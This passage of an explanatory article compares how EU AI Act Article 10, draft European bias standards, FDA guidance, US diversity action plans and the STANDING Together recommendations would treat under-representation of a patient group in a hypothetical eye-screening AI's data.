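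These safeguards protect patients but make repeated audits harder. After deleting the ethnicity data, the company could not recalculate its results by group when it updated the program, and outside researchers could not check the original calculation from the same records.

Article 4a replaced a paragraph of Article 10 that gave the permission only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. James Davenport, the mathematician who leads the European working group on data and bias standards, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) why the group was not standardising the earlier paragraph. He wrote that it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and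 asked how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

### When the European rules apply

No company has to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for high-risk systems with listed purposes, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, through an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

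The later date would apply to the eye program. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a medical device containing AI counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most AI devices. The manufacturer must then comply with both device law and the AI Act.

However, the requirements may change before 2028. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements can be limited for AI in regulated products, and under what conditions. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.

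### The unfinished European standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn the general wording of Article 10 into procedures that a company can follow. If a company meets a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the responsible European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only a standard on quality management was ready.

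One of two drafts on the composition of data is prEN 18284. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for it, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes metrics and methods for assessing whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. A measure like the PPR could therefore become part of European practice, although defining a metric is different from setting a minimum value for it.

The other draft, prEN 18283, covers bias in both data and models. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, dates the current version to November 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes the main steps:

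1. The company identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
2. It chooses a measure of bias for each risk and justifies the choice, since no system can do best on every measure at once.
3. It decides how much error it will tolerate before it tests the system.
4. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

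Companies must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing what happens in real use, which could leave serious problems undiscovered. Napolitano cites an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into job advertisements on Facebook in France. The advertisers had not targeted either sex, but women made up 93% of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown advertisements for mechanics.

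Until these standards are ready, companies can use less formal documents. *Standardised bias?* mentions a European technical report and a technical specification, neither of which is a standard. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI, a third European standards body, has published 18 data quality metrics, and that tests on real datasets uncovered gender bias. None of these documents gives a company the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

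### FDA guidance and diversity plans

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on devices that contain AI. It recommends that companies describe where their training and test data came from and how well the data represent the patients who will use the device in the United States. It also recommends reporting performance by subgroup, such as by sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, so a company may meet the underlying legal requirements in another way.

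A 2022 US law requires diversity action plans for late-stage drug trials and many device studies. In each plan, the sponsor sets goals for enrolling participants by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justifies them and explains how it will meet them. The requirement covers only studies that start enrolling participants at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. The FDA issued a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it the next month under a court order. It may have revised or withdrawn the draft since early 2025.

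The plans would probably affect few AI devices. Mirugwe reports that 96.4% of AI devices in the United States reached the market without clinical trial evidence, through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company that tests a program on stored photographs may never enrol a participant.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

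*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project. Some cover how people who assemble health datasets should document the data's contents and limitations. The others aim to help people who use the datasets find and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities.

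The project treats missing documentation as a limitation in itself. Alderman and colleagues describe several ways a group can be obscured or lost in a dataset. Curators may merge it into an "other" category, fail to record combinations such as age and gender, or delete people who don't fit the available categories. Each practice can also distort a PPR, which depends on the recorded categories.

The recommendations came from rounds of voting. In the first, 194 people from 25 countries considered 30 proposals, and 106 people completed the second. A final meeting of 26 people cut the proposals from 32 to 29. The project also tried out a draft on datasets about COVID-19, mammography and heart failure. This process shows broad agreement about good practice, but it doesn't test whether devices work better when developers follow the recommendations.

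### What the company would have to show

The table shows how each document applies to the eye program, assuming the final versions of the draft standard and the FDA documents keep the provisions described above.

| Document | Rule on group shares and results | What the company would do about a PPR of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | No numerical threshold or requirement of proportional balance; companies must examine the data for bias | Define the intended patients, justify relying on 1,400 records from the group, and plan how to fill any gap that prevents compliance |
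| Draft bias standard, prEN 18283 | Each company sets its own error tolerances and must test its data and outputs | Name the group in the bias profile, choose a measure such as the true positive rate, fix a tolerance and then test |
| FDA draft on AI devices | No numerical threshold; data should represent the intended patients, with results by subgroup | Explain the difference between 14% and 20%, and report the 85% detection rate with its uncertainty |
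| US diversity action plan | Each sponsor sets its own goals, informed by who has the disease, which comes closest to proportional balance | If it runs a clinical study that needs a plan, set a goal such as 20% and explain how it will recruit enough people |
| STANDING Together | No pass mark; calls for documentation and testing across groups | Disclose the shortfall as a limitation and test whether the program works worse for the group |

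The draft bias standard could be the most demanding of these for small groups. Napolitano writes that a company would have to show that its system is acceptable, rather than passing unless someone proves a fault. Suppose the eye company requires a true positive rate of at least 80% in every group. Its result of 34 out of 40 is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 94%. An auditor looking for proof of a fault would pass the program because 85% is above the minimum, but one who required the whole interval to be above 80% would reject it.

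At the same detection rate, the program would need about 200 people with the disease from this group to satisfy the stricter auditor. Raising the group's PPR to 1 in a test set of 2,000 would supply only about 57 such people.

### How often companies disclose the data

The public often can't check a device's data against any standard. Mirugwe cites a review of the decade to 2025 which found that companies disclosed the demographic composition of their training data for fewer than 30% of authorised devices, though practice changed over that period. This percentage covers only public disclosure. Companies may know the composition of their data, and may have shown it to regulators, without publishing it. The percentage also doesn't show whether the undisclosed datasets were unbalanced.

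Mirugwe calls for companies to report performance by subgroup as well, and gives the example of a tool that is 92% accurate overall but 74% accurate in one subgroup. If that subgroup makes up a tenth of patients, accuracy for everyone else is 94%, so the subgroup's poor result barely lowers the overall figure.

The EU rules may not give patients much more information. Napolitano notes that the bias profile would stay between the company and the authorities, and that most companies with systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment, will assess their own compliance. A job applicant rejected by a program would have no right to know in advance which measure of fairness the company chose or how much error it accepted.

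### The case for and against a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold, such as a PPR of at least 0.8 for every group, would limit this discretion. An auditor could check it with two percentages per group and no access to the model. Companies would know in advance how many people to recruit, and they couldn't choose the fairness measure that made their product look best. Such a rule would be especially useful where companies assess themselves, provided they had to publish the figures.

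But a threshold on shares can be easy to evade. The eye company has 8,600 training records from patients outside the group. If it deleted 1,250 of them, the group's share of the data would rise to 16% and its PPR to 0.8, even though the company had not added anyone from the group. The company might also be able to choose a more favourable reference population.

A threshold could also discourage the good practice of oversampling small groups. In the earlier example of a random test sample with extra people from a 2% group, that group's PPR would be about 14, far above the usual upper limit of 1.2. A rule with only a lower limit would not penalise that group's share, but the larger group's PPR would fall to about 0.74, so the test set would still fail.

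Companies would find it harder to evade a requirement to publish the number of records and the results for every group, whatever the PPR. If the eye company deleted other patients' records, it would still have 1,400 records from the under-represented group, and 40 people from that group with the disease to test the program on.
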